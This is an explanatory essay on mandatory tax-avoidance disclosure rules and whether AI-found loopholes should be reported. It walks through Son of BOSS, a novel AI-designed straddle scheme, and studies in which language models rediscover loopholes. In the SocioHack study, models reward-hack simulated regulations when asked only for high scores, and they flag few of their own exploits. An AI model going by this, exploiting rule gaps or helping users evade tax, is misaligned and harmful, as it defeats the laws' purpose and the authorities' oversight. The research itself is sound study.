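# Should regulatory loopholes found by AI have to be disclosed?

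## Tax avoidance, loopholes and the duty to report them

Mandatory disclosure rules require the people who design, sell or use certain tax-avoidance schemes to report them to the tax authority, usually before anyone uses the scheme or soon afterwards. Banks have a somewhat similar duty to report customers they suspect of money laundering. The tax duty is more unusual because it covers schemes whose users claim to be acting within the law, and some of those users turn out to be right.

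### Evasion, avoidance and planning

Tax evasion is illegal concealment, such as leaving a shop's cash sales out of the books or hiding a foreign account. Ordinary tax planning uses the rules as lawmakers intended. For example, a worker may pay into a pension because the contributions are deductible, and the legislature created that deduction to encourage saving. Tax avoidance lies between the two. Taxpayers arrange their affairs to pay less tax in a way they claim is lawful but lawmakers did not intend. They do this through a loophole, a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose that lets someone comply with the text while defeating the purpose.

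People disagree about which kinds of tax avoidance are acceptable. Towards the end of the year, many American investors sell shares that have fallen, keep those that have risen and buy something similar to what they sold, so that they can claim the loss while their portfolio hardly changes. US law denies them the loss only if the replacement is "substantially identical". In "Regulatory Arbitrage" (Texas Law Review, 2010), the US tax scholar Victor Fleischer counts this among the techniques that the system tolerates. He worries about schemes that lawyers design to meet the letter of the law while undermining its spirit, and that work only until the government discovers the loophole and closes it. Such schemes date back at least to ancient Rome, where small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection until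 the emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368.

Regulatory arbitrage, the term in Fleischer's title, means shaping a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment, whether under tax, banking or securities law. Fleischer calls the technique "perfectly legal". Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that scholars should drop that phrase and ask, among other things, whether the people behind a transaction reasonably believed that it deserved the favourable treatment. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for cases in which nobody can say with confidence whether conduct is lawful avoidance or illegal evasion. Pollman (2019) takes up the term in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* when discussing technology companies.

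### A worked example: Son of BOSS

The "Son of BOSS" tax shelter, which American advisers sold around 2000, shows how a loophole works in practice. Explaining it requires two terms, call option and basis. A call option is the right to buy something, such as a sum of foreign currency, at a fixed price by a certain date. The buyer pays a premium for this right, and the seller must deliver if the buyer exercises it. Basis is the amount an owner counts as invested in an asset for tax purposes. When the owner sells the asset, the taxable gain or loss is the sale price minus the basis.

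Suppose a taxpayer has just made a large profit and wants a loss to offset it. The taxpayer buys a call option for $1,000,000 and at the same time sells a nearly identical one, with a slightly higher strike price and the same expiry date, for $990,000. The two positions almost cancel out, and the net outlay is $10,000. The taxpayer then moves both options into a partnership and later sells the partnership interest for its market value, about $10,000.

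The scheme depends on the partner's basis, which falls under section 752 of the US tax code when the partnership takes over the partner's liabilities. The promoters, who designed and sold the scheme, added the cost of the purchased option to the basis and argued that the obligation under the sold option did not count as a liability.

| | Counting both options | Ignoring the sold option |
|---|---|---|
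| Cost of the option bought | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Obligation under the option sold | –$990,000 | left out |
| Basis in the partnership | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sale price of the interest | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss for tax purposes | $0 | $990,000 |

At a tax rate of 20 percent, the paper loss would save $198,000.

Real deals had similar proportions. Three brothers named Ervin sold their cable business in 1999 at a profit of more than $40 million. According to an account of the *Jade Trading* case in Tax Notes, a US tax publication, each brother's company bought a euro option from the insurer AIG for $15,000,020, sold AIG another for $14,850,018, and paid only the difference of $150,002. Each then claimed a loss of almost $15 million. Such deals were sold as a product, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen arranged about ten of these option spreads between 1999 and 2001, earning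 an estimated $14.7 million in fees, according to another case reported in Tax Notes.

The promoters' reading had some support in case law. In a 1975 decision, *Helmer v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court had declined to treat obligations under an option as partnership liabilities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, relied instead on the purpose of the law. Its public notice *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000) said that a deductible loss must be genuine and reflect actual economic consequences, and that these losses did not qualify. *Son of Boss Tax Shelter* (2003), guidance for the IRS's own lawyers, added that an existing anti-abuse rule allowed the agency to recast a partnership deal even if it fell "within the literal words of a particular statutory or regulatory provision". By then the government had also fixed the wording through temporary regulations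 in June 2003, which defined a liability to include any fixed or contingent obligation to pay and applied retroactively to deals made after 18 October 1999.

### Why the tax authority is the last to know

Fleischer describes a business deal as having three parties: a buyer, a seller and a government that takes a share through taxes and other regulatory costs. Only the buyer and seller negotiate. The government wrote its rules beforehand and normally cannot change them partway through, but the other two can restructure the deal to reduce the government's share and split the savings. Nothing in this arrangement requires them to tell the government what they did.

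The tax authority receives a tax return, which shows results but not the scheme that produced them. A Son of BOSS return showed a loss on the sale of a partnership interest, and people often make genuine losses on such sales. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, compares the tax inspector to someone who watches a dove fly out of a magician's hat and knows there is a trick but cannot see how it works. A company that declares no profit may be avoiding tax, or it may have made no profit, as a tour operator might in a pandemic. Some Son of BOSS promoters made the shelter even harder to detect by advising clients to run both it and their real gains through a trust and report only the small net figure. This was evasion rather than avoidance, and the IRS warned that anyone who wilfully hid gains in this way might be committing a crime.

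The government's response took years. The Ervin brothers bought their options in 1999. The IRS published its notice in September 2000, and the new regulations came in June 2003. The agency did not offer investors a general settlement until May 2004 (Mondaq, 2004).

Waiting for the market to close a regulatory loophole does not work, as Partnoy's article explains. When two equivalent goods have different prices for ordinary reasons, traders buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. Partnoy compares a $100 share, which a bank must back with extra capital at a cost of 1 percent, with a derivative that has the same economic effect but half the capital charge. Holding the share costs $101, and holding the derivative costs $100.50. Trading cannot remove this gap because the rule creates it. The gap lasts until lawmakers change the rule, and they can only do that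 if they know the gap exists.

### What a report is for

In a 2015 discussion draft, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that drafts common tax standards, named three objectives for disclosure rules. According to FM Magazine's *OECD releases draft mandatory disclosure rules*, the rules were meant to provide early information about avoidance schemes, identify the schemes and their users and promoters, and deter people from promoting and using them.

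Early reports of a scheme are valuable because tax returns arrive after the tax year has ended and audits may follow years later. A report can reach officials while the scheme has few customers, and they can then ask for a change in the law or warn taxpayers against using it. If officials also know who uses the scheme, inspectors do not have to guess which of several thousand partnership losses are artificial, and taxpayers who stayed away from it are less likely to face questions. Reporting also deters both buyers and sellers. Buyers expect the authority to look at their returns, and sellers expect the scheme to have a shorter life, which the Tax Justice Network points out hurts them most when their fee depends on the tax saved.

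The Son of BOSS tax shelter suggests that a duty to report is not enough by itself. Promoters sold it even though the United States had required tax shelters to be registered since 1984. In its 2000 notice, the IRS said that the schemes might already fall under those rules and under newer ones from February 2000, and it reminded promoters who had failed to register of the penalties.

A report to an authority normally stays confidential, while publication makes the details of a scheme available to everyone. Some readers will use them to copy the scheme as long as the loophole is open. The IRS published the mechanics of Son of BOSS, including a worked example, but it announced in the same document that it would disallow the losses. Confidentiality has drawbacks too. Pollman argues that public disapproval can restrain companies that exploit gaps in the law, but only when the public can see what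 they are doing. Her main example is Uber, which lost its London licence for a time in 2017 after scandals that included a software tool for dodging enforcement officers. A confidential report to a tax office creates no such pressure, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials acted on it.

In 1984 the United States began requiring promoters to report tax avoidance schemes. In 2000 it extended the duty to taxpayers who took part in listed transactions, which are schemes the IRS has named as abusive (Michel 2026, *Indicator deep dive*). The United Kingdom introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime in 2004. The OECD's *Mandatory Disclosure Rules, Action 12* (2015) offered non-binding recommendations as best practice, but few countries adopted them. In 2018 an EU directive, DAC6, made it compulsory to report certain cross-border arrangements. In 2026, 33 jurisdictions,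 most of them in the EU, told the OECD that they had mandatory disclosure rules, according to the OECD's *BEPS Actions*. These regimes typically identify reportable schemes by hallmarks, which are listed features such as a confidentiality clause.

### What keeps avoidance in check

Tax avoidance is far less common than the number of gaps in the law would suggest. Fleischer's article largely tries to explain why, and it names five constraints: legal rules against abuse, transaction costs, professional norms, personal ethics and politics. Much of the article is about transaction costs, which include the costs of searching for a deal and a partner, finding out what the other side knows, negotiating and drafting, and checking afterwards that everyone keeps to the agreement. For example, a company that would be cheapest to run as a Delaware corporation will incorporate in Bermuda for tax reasons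 only if the tax saved exceeds the extra costs.

Fleischer cites an earlier study of corporate takeovers by Ronald Gilson, Myron Scholes and Mark Wolfson, who observed that companies realise far less than all the tax gains open to them and attributed this to information and transaction costs. Legal skill is among the most expensive inputs. Where the law is unclear, somebody has to argue from precedent and tell a good analogy from a bad one, and few firms can do this at the most advanced level. As a result, Fleischer argues, large, well-advised companies can treat broad stretches of regulation as optional, while start-ups and family businesses mostly comply. Fleischer also interviewed about a dozen New York lawyers, whose remarks serve as illustration rather than data.

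Cheap machine search would change this calculation. Suppose that finding, vetting and documenting a scheme costs $150,000. The taxpayer in the example above, with $198,000 to save, comes out ahead. A neighbour with a gain of $100,000 could save at most $20,000 at the same rate, and would lose money by trying. If an AI system can read the whole tax code, test combinations of provisions and draft the papers for $5,000, the neighbour has a reason to try too, even though the law hasn't changed. Language models have already found loopholes of this kind in experiments. The plan could also be tailored to one person, so no promoter would be selling it to others and inspectors would have no marketing to notice.

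It is uncertain how much easier AI would make tax avoidance, because it does not affect every obstacle equally. The Ervin brothers needed AIG to take the other side of their trade, and AI does not supply a counterparty. Nor does it remove the risk that a court will look past the paperwork to the substance of a deal, and even if AI produced many schemes, most might fail. However, a lawyer with a reputation to protect may refuse to approve a plan, and a taxpayer who works alone with a model avoids that check. Losing it may matter little, since Fleischer thought that professional and ethical restraint had become almost "quaint" in practice.

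Some loopholes that AI systems find may also do no harm. Fleischer holds that the best amount of regulatory arbitrage is above zero, since some regulations serve the interest groups that lobbied for them and the public may gain when people get around those rules. Whether a plan complies with the law doesn't depend on whether a law firm partner or software devised it, which is a reason to doubt that its origin should matter.

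Still, lawmakers designed the existing duties for human promoters with clients and fees. An AI-found strategy, meaning a plan that exploits a loophole and whose decisive step came from an AI system, may have no such promoter. The system has a developer, the company that trained the model, and a deployer, the company or person using it. If the system is an agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, it may use the loophole before any human has recognised it as one. Should the law require developers or deployers to report such strategies, in tax and in other regulated fields, and could they know enough to do so?

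## What AI systems have found in legal rules so far

Most of the evidence that AI systems find legal loopholes comes from experiments in which researchers give a program a set of rules and compare its plans with loopholes that people found earlier. It matters whether the researchers ask for loopholes or give the program some other goal, because a company can see when a customer asks its system for a tax shelter, but it may never notice a shelter that the system comes across while doing something else.

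### Searching for tax schemes on request

A program can find a tax scheme without a language model if someone has first turned the law into code. For *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles coded a selection of company and tax rules from the United States, Europe and Bermuda and had a search program build corporate groups under them. Starting with a US parent company that owned a technology patent, the program could set up subsidiaries, license the patent or transfer it once. The researchers fixed the revenue in each country, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland, and treated Bermuda purely as a tax haven.

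They then compared the groups that did business in all four main countries. Since these groups had the same sales, they should have kept roughly the same profit after tax, but some kept far more than others. Their profits clustered at distinct levels, and the groups at the highest level relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions. A second program searched for what the most profitable groups had in common and found an arrangement in which an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it onward. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

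The researchers knew which scheme they were looking for and chose the rules accordingly, so this was a rediscovery under favourable conditions. The main obstacle was coding the law. In March 2025, Fratrič and colleagues reported that even the larger language models they tried did not do this well enough. *Law And Order* (October 2026) tests much newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on this step by having them turn US tax forms and instructions into working code. It scores them on whether they compute the right tax for 51 sample returns, not on whether they can find a loophole.

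*Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set two language-model agents against each other. A planner invented transactions that reduced tax without looking suspicious, and an auditor wrote patterns to catch them. Both worked on one known shelter, the Installment Bogus Optional Basis scheme, in a simulated network of taxpayers. The planner consistently found the scheme, and also found variants that worked better than the known ones. As each agent adapted to the other, the advantage moved back and forth.

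### A tax plan that appears to be new

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) worked with the text of the law itself. Their dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 US tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's register of listed transactions. Public descriptions leave out details a taxpayer would need, so a tax expert spent at least nine hours reconstructing each one. In one strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. Five steps involving a trust give a US taxpayer the $80 loss, while the foreigner keeps property rights worth $20.

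The researchers gave two models the facts, the goals and the relevant legal texts for each strategy and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert graded the plans from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to those that worked under the texts supplied and made basic commercial sense, even if they differed from the known scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview received a 3 for 11 of its 36 plans and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 for 7. Both models date from 2024. The researchers also made the task considerably easier by picking out a few provisions from the hundreds of thousands of pages of US tax law.

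One of the 11 plans appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, a pool in which a bank invests money for several clients, who each pay tax on their own share of the gains and losses. It also uses a straddle, a pair of financial positions in which one "leg" gains whatever the other loses. The plan works as follows:

1. The taxpayer becomes the largest participant in the fund, and the fund enters into a straddle.
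2. Once the two legs have moved apart, the fund disposes of the losing one. Most of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
3. The other participants put in more money, which raises their share of the fund and shrinks the taxpayer's.
4. In a later accounting period of the same tax year, the fund disposes of the winning leg. Most of the gain goes to the others.

Suppose that each leg moves by $1,000,000 and that the taxpayer's share falls from 90 percent to 10 percent between the two sales.

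| | Taxpayer | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss | –$900,000 | –$100,000 |
| Share of the gain | +$100,000 | +$900,000 |
| Result for tax purposes | –$800,000 | +$800,000 |

The straddle as a whole broke even, but the taxpayer has an $800,000 loss to deduct. The others have a matching gain, so the group comes out ahead only if those others pay tax at a lower rate or have their own losses to set against the gain. Congress restricted straddles long ago to stop people from taking the loss in one year and the gain in a later one. The plan avoids that restriction because the fund sells both legs in the same year.

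Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other material for the same idea and did not find it. They concede that the model might have seen private tax-planning papers in training, but think this unlikely because advisers and their clients guard such papers closely. The prompt was based on a known strategy that also used common trust funds and straddles, so it already contained these elements, and the model combined them differently. No court has ruled on the plan. The expert assessed it under the legal texts in the prompt, but a judge could apply other doctrines, such as the requirement that a loss be genuine, which the IRS used against Son of BOSS.

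The models were much worse at recognising plans that fail. For every strategy in the dataset, the researchers wrote a version with one step changed so that it could not work. They asked four models whether each altered plan was at least "viable", meaning that someone could make a respectable legal case for it. In US practice this roughly matches the standard that can protect taxpayers from penalties if they disclose what they did. A competent expert would have rejected all 36 altered plans. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20, and Llama 3.3, an older open model, accepted 31.

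When the researchers asked whether the plans were "correct", the first three models accepted none. That result means little, because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until those models rejected them. In a separate test the models graded the plans that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had written, and their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. A company that used models like these to decide which plans to report would send the authority many that do not work.

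### Flaws planted in statutes

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, studied a more disruptive kind of legal flaw. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They define a legal zero-day as an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone points it out, without a court case first. Their main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members turned out to hold a second citizenship without knowing it. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

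To test whether AI could find such flaws, lawyers took real statutes and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. One change narrowed a few technical definitions so that the act no longer covered conduct it was meant to prohibit. Six models acted as reviewers checking a bill for the Australian government's drafting office. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the planted flaw most often, 10 percent of the time, and the weakest model found it less than 2 percent of the time. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, so the order of the models means little.

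The test had only nine puzzles, from Australia, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil, according to *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026). Four were not solved by any model, and detection rates for the other five ranged from 3 to 30 percent. The models had no search engine or other tools. They also had to find one particular flaw in a long text, whereas o1-preview was given a goal and could reach it by any route that worked. All six models date from the spring of 2025, so the scores are a historical baseline and a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

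### Loopholes that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, people asked for tax savings or legal flaws. A June 2026 study made no such request and instead used reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give the kind that scored well. Models trained this way often learn to score well by means their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) suspected that models would exploit regulations in the same way, because regulations also set measurable conditions and leave much of their purpose unstated.

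SocioHack is a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 use real rules that were later amended to close loopholes, with the amendments removed. They cover subjects such as share trading by company insiders, corporate tax, bankruptcy and credit-card rewards. Another 20 are artificial systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into invented worlds.

The model under training was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. It read a description of its role, the rules in force and a table of points, and its task was to score as high as possible. In the airline example it played a passenger who earns a point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. In each of ten rounds, the training went like this:

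1. The model wrote six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, acting as a simulator, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and added up the points. The model under training never saw the list or the formulas behind the consequences.
3. A plan that broke a current rule earned no reward. Any other plan earned more the higher it ranked among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
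4. When a plan had exploited a loophole, the system wrote a new rule to close it, known as a patch, and added it to the rules for the next round.

Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but the set-up pushed it to do so, because each patch closed a route that had worked and the bonus rewarded finding another. Over the ten rounds, the model found the loopholes behind 61.25 percent of the real amendments (its recall), and 90.85 percent of its strategies matched a loophole that somebody later closed (its precision).

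Training explains less of this than one would think from the headline figures. The untrained model already reached 53.75 percent recall when the researchers had it write 60 plans in one go, with no patches. They also tried repeatedly prompting the model with the growing list of patches and, separately, breeding new plans from the best earlier ones. The table gives each method's recall in percent.

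| Method | Historical rules | Artificial rules | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 plans at once, no training | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Breeding from the best plans | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning ranked first only on the historical rules, and the untrained model did better in the invented worlds. The second result may matter more for a reporting duty, since it suggests that an ordinary model will propose loopholes if someone asks it for the best result under a set of rules. Training does still seem to teach something general. A model trained on the historical rules did better on the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets, and the largest gap was more than 15 percentage points.

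The results have other possible explanations. The historical loopholes are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. That is less likely for the invented worlds, where every method still found at least half of the planted loopholes. The model might also have learned the simulator's quirks instead of the gaps in the rules, but when researchers showed it pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would rank higher, it was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. An AI judge decided which strategies matched which amendments. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but it sometimes counted a plan as a match when the plan only did what the amendment required.

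In the airline case, for example, the model's plan included hidden-city ticketing. A ticket with a change of planes can cost less than a ticket to the connecting city, so travellers who want to go only that far buy the longer ticket and leave the airport there. The plan also included booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead and comparing fuel surcharges. For hidden-city trips, it included taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would travel on to the final destination, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the bookings so that the airline would not notice.

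Liu and colleagues count this one plan as a match for nine of the ten amendments in the airline case. A plan that lists many tricks will match many amendments, and they acknowledge that their method may give too much credit to broad strategies. The rules in this case are also an airline's contract with its passengers, not a statute, so the example is not closely comparable to tax law.

The safeguards that the researchers tried did little. The model often refused when told bluntly to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when asked for a high score, although the plans exploited the same kinds of gaps. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent of them as exploitative. It fairly reliably flagged plans that raised obvious legal or ethical problems, but it tended to miss procedural ambiguities and gaps that arise when several rules interact.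 A deployer who relied on the model to refuse or to flag loopholes would therefore miss most of those that a reporting duty is meant to cover. A stronger model might judge its own plans better, but the study did not include any of the leading commercial models.

Raising the penalties in the points table to up to twenty times their original size delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total number the model found. Patching also had limits. In a longer run of 100 rounds on five of the rule systems, the model kept finding loopholes, including 65 in the airline case. Its scores mostly peaked early, and many later plans reused the old trick with wording adjusted to fit the new rule. In a drug-patent case, the model found loopholes in roughly the order in which US law had closed them.

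Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "totally unsurprising" in issue 460 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, because the tasks are essentially tests of ability with some "grey morality" added. He still expects the large number of attempts to cause trouble and describes an "institutional DDoS", after the attacks that disable a website by flooding it with requests. SocioHack cannot confirm or rule that out. Liu and colleagues present their study as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of economic damage, and none of the model's plans left the simulation.

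### Flaws in laws now in force

In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, published in October 2026, Ringe and Folkerts used language models to look for current German regulations that are partly void. The German parliament can authorise the government to fill in the details of a statute by regulation. The constitution requires every such regulation to cite the provision that authorises it, and any part that the cited provision does not cover is void.

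One of Ringe and Folkerts's examples concerns an expert council that advises the labour ministry on occupational diseases. A regulation of July 2026 made the council's working papers confidential. Ringe and Folkerts say that the power to make that rule comes from subsection 1a of the relevant section of the social code, but that the government cited only subsection 1, so the rule "may be void". The government might answer that subsection 1a itself refers to "the regulation under subsection 1", so the citation was close enough. Ringe and Folkerts also note that courts neutralise most exploits through interpretation.

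The researchers report a "substantial number" of such flaws that, as far as they know, no one had recorded before, and they published only those they thought could do no serious harm. The missing citation is a drafting error, which is simpler than a tax shelter and easier to repair. But it is in a law that applies today, and people with access to a language model found it without the hidden answer key that the earlier experiments relied on.

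### Evidence of real use

Some observers expect AI to find many more loopholes. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in 2021 that AI would one day hack legal systems the way people hack computers. His *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) describes the German findings as "still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming". Shapiro's *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because they take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them.

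These are expectations about practice, but the evidence so far comes from research. None of the work described here documents a company, adviser or taxpayer using an AI-found strategy to save money or avoid a regulation.

Little can be inferred from that silence, because researchers who find loopholes have reason to withhold them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with researchers at the IRS but released only five to the public, so as not to help people avoid tax. Anyone who profits from a loophole has a stronger reason to keep it secret, and a tax return would not show that a language model had designed the plan behind it.

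## Which schemes must be reported

A duty to report loopholes has to cover schemes that nobody in government has seen yet, because lawmakers would close any loophole they could describe exactly. Legislators can write such a duty by letting the tax authority name the schemes it knows, together with close copies, or by listing hallmarks, the features that unknown schemes tend to share. The EU relied on hallmarks in DAC6, formally the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2018/822* (2018). According to its preamble, listing warning signs works better than defining aggressive tax planning, because tax planners keep adjusting their arrangements in response to countermeasures.

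### Naming known schemes

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) requires disclosure of both listed transactions, which are schemes the IRS has named, and deals "substantially similar to" them. A deal is substantially similar if it aims at the same kind of tax result and either has similar facts or uses a similar strategy. Taxpayers must read these words broadly, in favour of disclosure. A promoter who replaced the currency options in Son of BOSS with another pair of offsetting positions would still have had to report the new version.

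A list tells taxpayers fairly clearly what to report, but the authority must first find the scheme another way. The IRS listed Son of BOSS only after the Ervin brothers had bought their options. A national list also doesn't help other countries. *Targeting Tax Avoidance Enablers* (Noked and Marcone, 2023) describes the Cum-Ex schemes, in which investors claimed refunds twice for tax paid only once. US authorities had identified and prohibited similar schemes years before they appeared in Europe, yet American financial institutions went on promoting them there for nearly a decade.

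The IRS can now act somewhat earlier, though it still has to have heard of a deal first. A revision that began with the IRS's *AJCA Modifications to the Section 6011 Regulations* (2006) let it name "transactions of interest", which are deals it suspects are abusive but does not yet know enough about to judge.

### What the general hallmarks stand in for

The general hallmarks mostly describe how people sell a scheme rather than its legal content. Officials cannot predict the next idea, but they know how promoters tend to behave when they have a valuable one. *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, the guidance from the UK tax authority HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), describes the hallmarks as features that are meant to be recognisable to a promoter who is developing a product or starting to sell it.

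Secrecy is one such feature. A promoter who hides a scheme from competitors probably has a new idea that earns money, and one who hides it from the tax authority probably expects the government to stop it. HMRC sees a sign of secrecy when marketing material warns that a scheme has a limited "shelf life" because Parliament may act once it becomes known. The UK hallmark for secrecy from HMRC does not cover a scheme if promoters know that officials already understand it, for example from a court case. The hallmark therefore targets new schemes, which a list of known schemes cannot include.

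A premium fee suggests that the idea itself is valuable. Advisers normally charge for their time, so a client who pays far more than the hours justify is probably paying for the tax saving. In a 2019 case against a company called Hyrax, workers received a small salary and large loans that nobody expected them to repay. Hyrax kept a percentage of each worker's contract value, although it did roughly the same work for everyone. Judge Mosedale concluded that the charge rose with the expected tax saving and did not reflect the work. In another case that year, against EDF Tax, the fees came to about a quarter of the tax clients expected to save. HMRC does not count a fee as a premium merely because the adviser is in London, has a strong reputation or had to work quickly.

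Some advisers promise to return their fee if the tax result fails, or charge only if it succeeds. US law calls the first arrangement contractual protection and treats both as grounds for a report. The promise suggests that adviser and client both see a real chance of losing to the tax authority. It also gives the adviser a financial stake in keeping the scheme in use.

If a promoter can sell the same documents to anyone, many people can use the scheme before the authority reacts, and it probably has little to do with any client's business. The UK hallmark applies once a promoter makes a standard scheme available to two or more people, if its main purpose is a tax advantage or people would be unlikely to enter into it without one. In a 2021 case about a film investment scheme, the documents differed only in details such as the investors' names and the particular film rights. Judge Beare compared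 the investors' hope of a commercial profit to a bet on an outsider in a horse race.

These regimes differ on whether the telltale feature must be present. Under DAC6, a participant must have agreed to keep the arrangement confidential, or the adviser's fee must depend on the tax saved. The US confidentiality category covers a scheme only if an adviser imposes secrecy and receives at least $250,000 from a corporation or $50,000 from most other taxpayers. The UK requires only that a promoter might reasonably be expected to want secrecy or be able to charge a premium. One firm, Curzon Capital, had not received a premium fee, but the tribunal found this irrelevant because another promoter could have obtained one.

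The OECD let countries choose between factual and hypothetical tests, according to the accounting firm EY's summary, *OECD releases final report on mandatory disclosure rules under Action 12* (2015). A hypothetical test is harder to escape, because a scheme can still meet it after its secrecy clause is deleted, but it makes advisers guess what someone else would do. The International Chamber of Commerce strongly objected to hypothetical tests, especially for premium fees (ICC, 2015).

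### Hallmarks for known weak points

Specific hallmarks cover parts of the tax system where planners have found gaps before, most obviously paper losses like those in Son of BOSS. US law requires an individual to report a loss of at least $2 million in one year and a corporation to report one of at least $10 million, with exceptions for some ordinary losses. The UK hallmark has no minimum loss. It applies to schemes that a promoter expects to sell to more than one individual, where the losses are a main benefit and at least part of the arrangement would be unlikely without them.

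Other UK hallmarks deal with equipment leases, financial products and pay routed through third parties. The leasing hallmark covers only leases of more than two years, for a single asset worth at least £10 million or assets worth at least £25 million together. One further condition must hold, for instance that one party can deduct the cost of the equipment while another is outside corporation tax.

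A scheme that includes a financial product must be reported if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits of including the product and the scheme has either an uncommercial term or a "contrived or abnormal" step. HMRC says it looks for odd steps because loopholes are often very narrow, so people usually have to do something they would not otherwise do to fit through one. This hallmark is one of the few that depend on a scheme's structure rather than how it is sold.

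DAC6 has five groups of hallmarks, A to E. Group A contains the general ones: secrecy, fees tied to the tax advantage and standard documents. The other groups cover more specific risks:

- **B:** buying a loss-making company to use its losses, turning income into capital or another lightly taxed form, and sending money in a circle.
- **C:** deductible payments to a related company that pays little or no tax on them, claims for the same depreciation or double-tax relief in more than one country, and asset transfers that two countries value very differently.
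- **D:** ways around the automatic exchange of bank account information between countries, and chains of companies that hide the real owner.
- **E:** certain arrangements affecting transfer pricing, the prices that companies in one group charge each other. They include transfers of rights whose value is hard to estimate and large shifts of profit to another country.

Group D covers concealment, which is closer to evasion than to avoidance. The United Kingdom at first applied DAC6 but, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, replaced those rules with OECD-based ones for arrangements from 28 March 2023. The new rules cover account reporting and hidden ownership, and the domestic DOTAS regime continues alongside them.

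### The main benefit test

If a hallmark alone triggered reporting, many harmless deals would have to be reported. A company may keep a merger secret for commercial reasons, and banks use standard loan documents every day. The main benefit test filters these out by requiring a report only if a tax advantage is the main benefit, or one of the main benefits, that people could reasonably expect from the arrangement. Whatever the parties' motives, HMRC compares the value of the expected tax saving with the value of the deal's other likely benefits, and counts the saving as a main benefit if it is significant and not incidental.

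A company that issues a listed bond can often pay interest without withholding income tax. HMRC does not consider this tax advantage a main benefit, because the company issues the bond to raise money. In the Son of BOSS example, the taxpayer spent a net $10,000 on options and expected to save $198,000 in tax, so the trade was worth little to the taxpayer apart from the tax saving.

A scheme may have to be reported even if it would fail in court. Under UK law it is enough that people might expect the scheme to produce a tax advantage, which one judge called "a low threshold". In the Hyrax case, HMRC did not have to prove that the scheme was tax avoidance. A report is therefore not an admission of wrongdoing. Silence from the authority also does not mean approval, as DAC6 expressly states.

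The EU's main benefit test applies less broadly than the UK's. It covers hallmark groups A and B and a few payments in group C, such as those to a related company in a country with no corporate tax. Schemes in the rest of C, and in all of D and E, must be reported whether or not tax is a main benefit. The OECD had recommended leaving out the test for cross-border schemes, reasoning that their hallmarks would already target only arrangements of particular concern. US law has no general main benefit test and relies mainly on minimum amounts and exceptions.

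| Trigger | What it suggests | United States | United Kingdom (DOTAS) | EU (DAC6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named scheme | Officials know it and object or suspect abuse | Listed transactions, transactions of interest | No list for income tax | No list |
| Secrecy | The idea is new, or the authority would stop it | Adviser imposes it and earns a minimum fee | A promoter would want it | A participant agrees to it |
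| Fee | The client is buying a tax result | Refundable or contingent fee | A promoter could charge a premium or contingent fee | Fee depends on the tax advantage |
| Standard documents | The scheme can spread quickly | Not a category | Yes | Yes |
| Losses | The loss may exist only on paper | Large losses | Loss schemes for individuals | Purchase of a loss-making company |
| Main benefit test | Tax matters more than business | No general test | All hallmarks | A, B and part of C |

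### Son of BOSS under the three regimes

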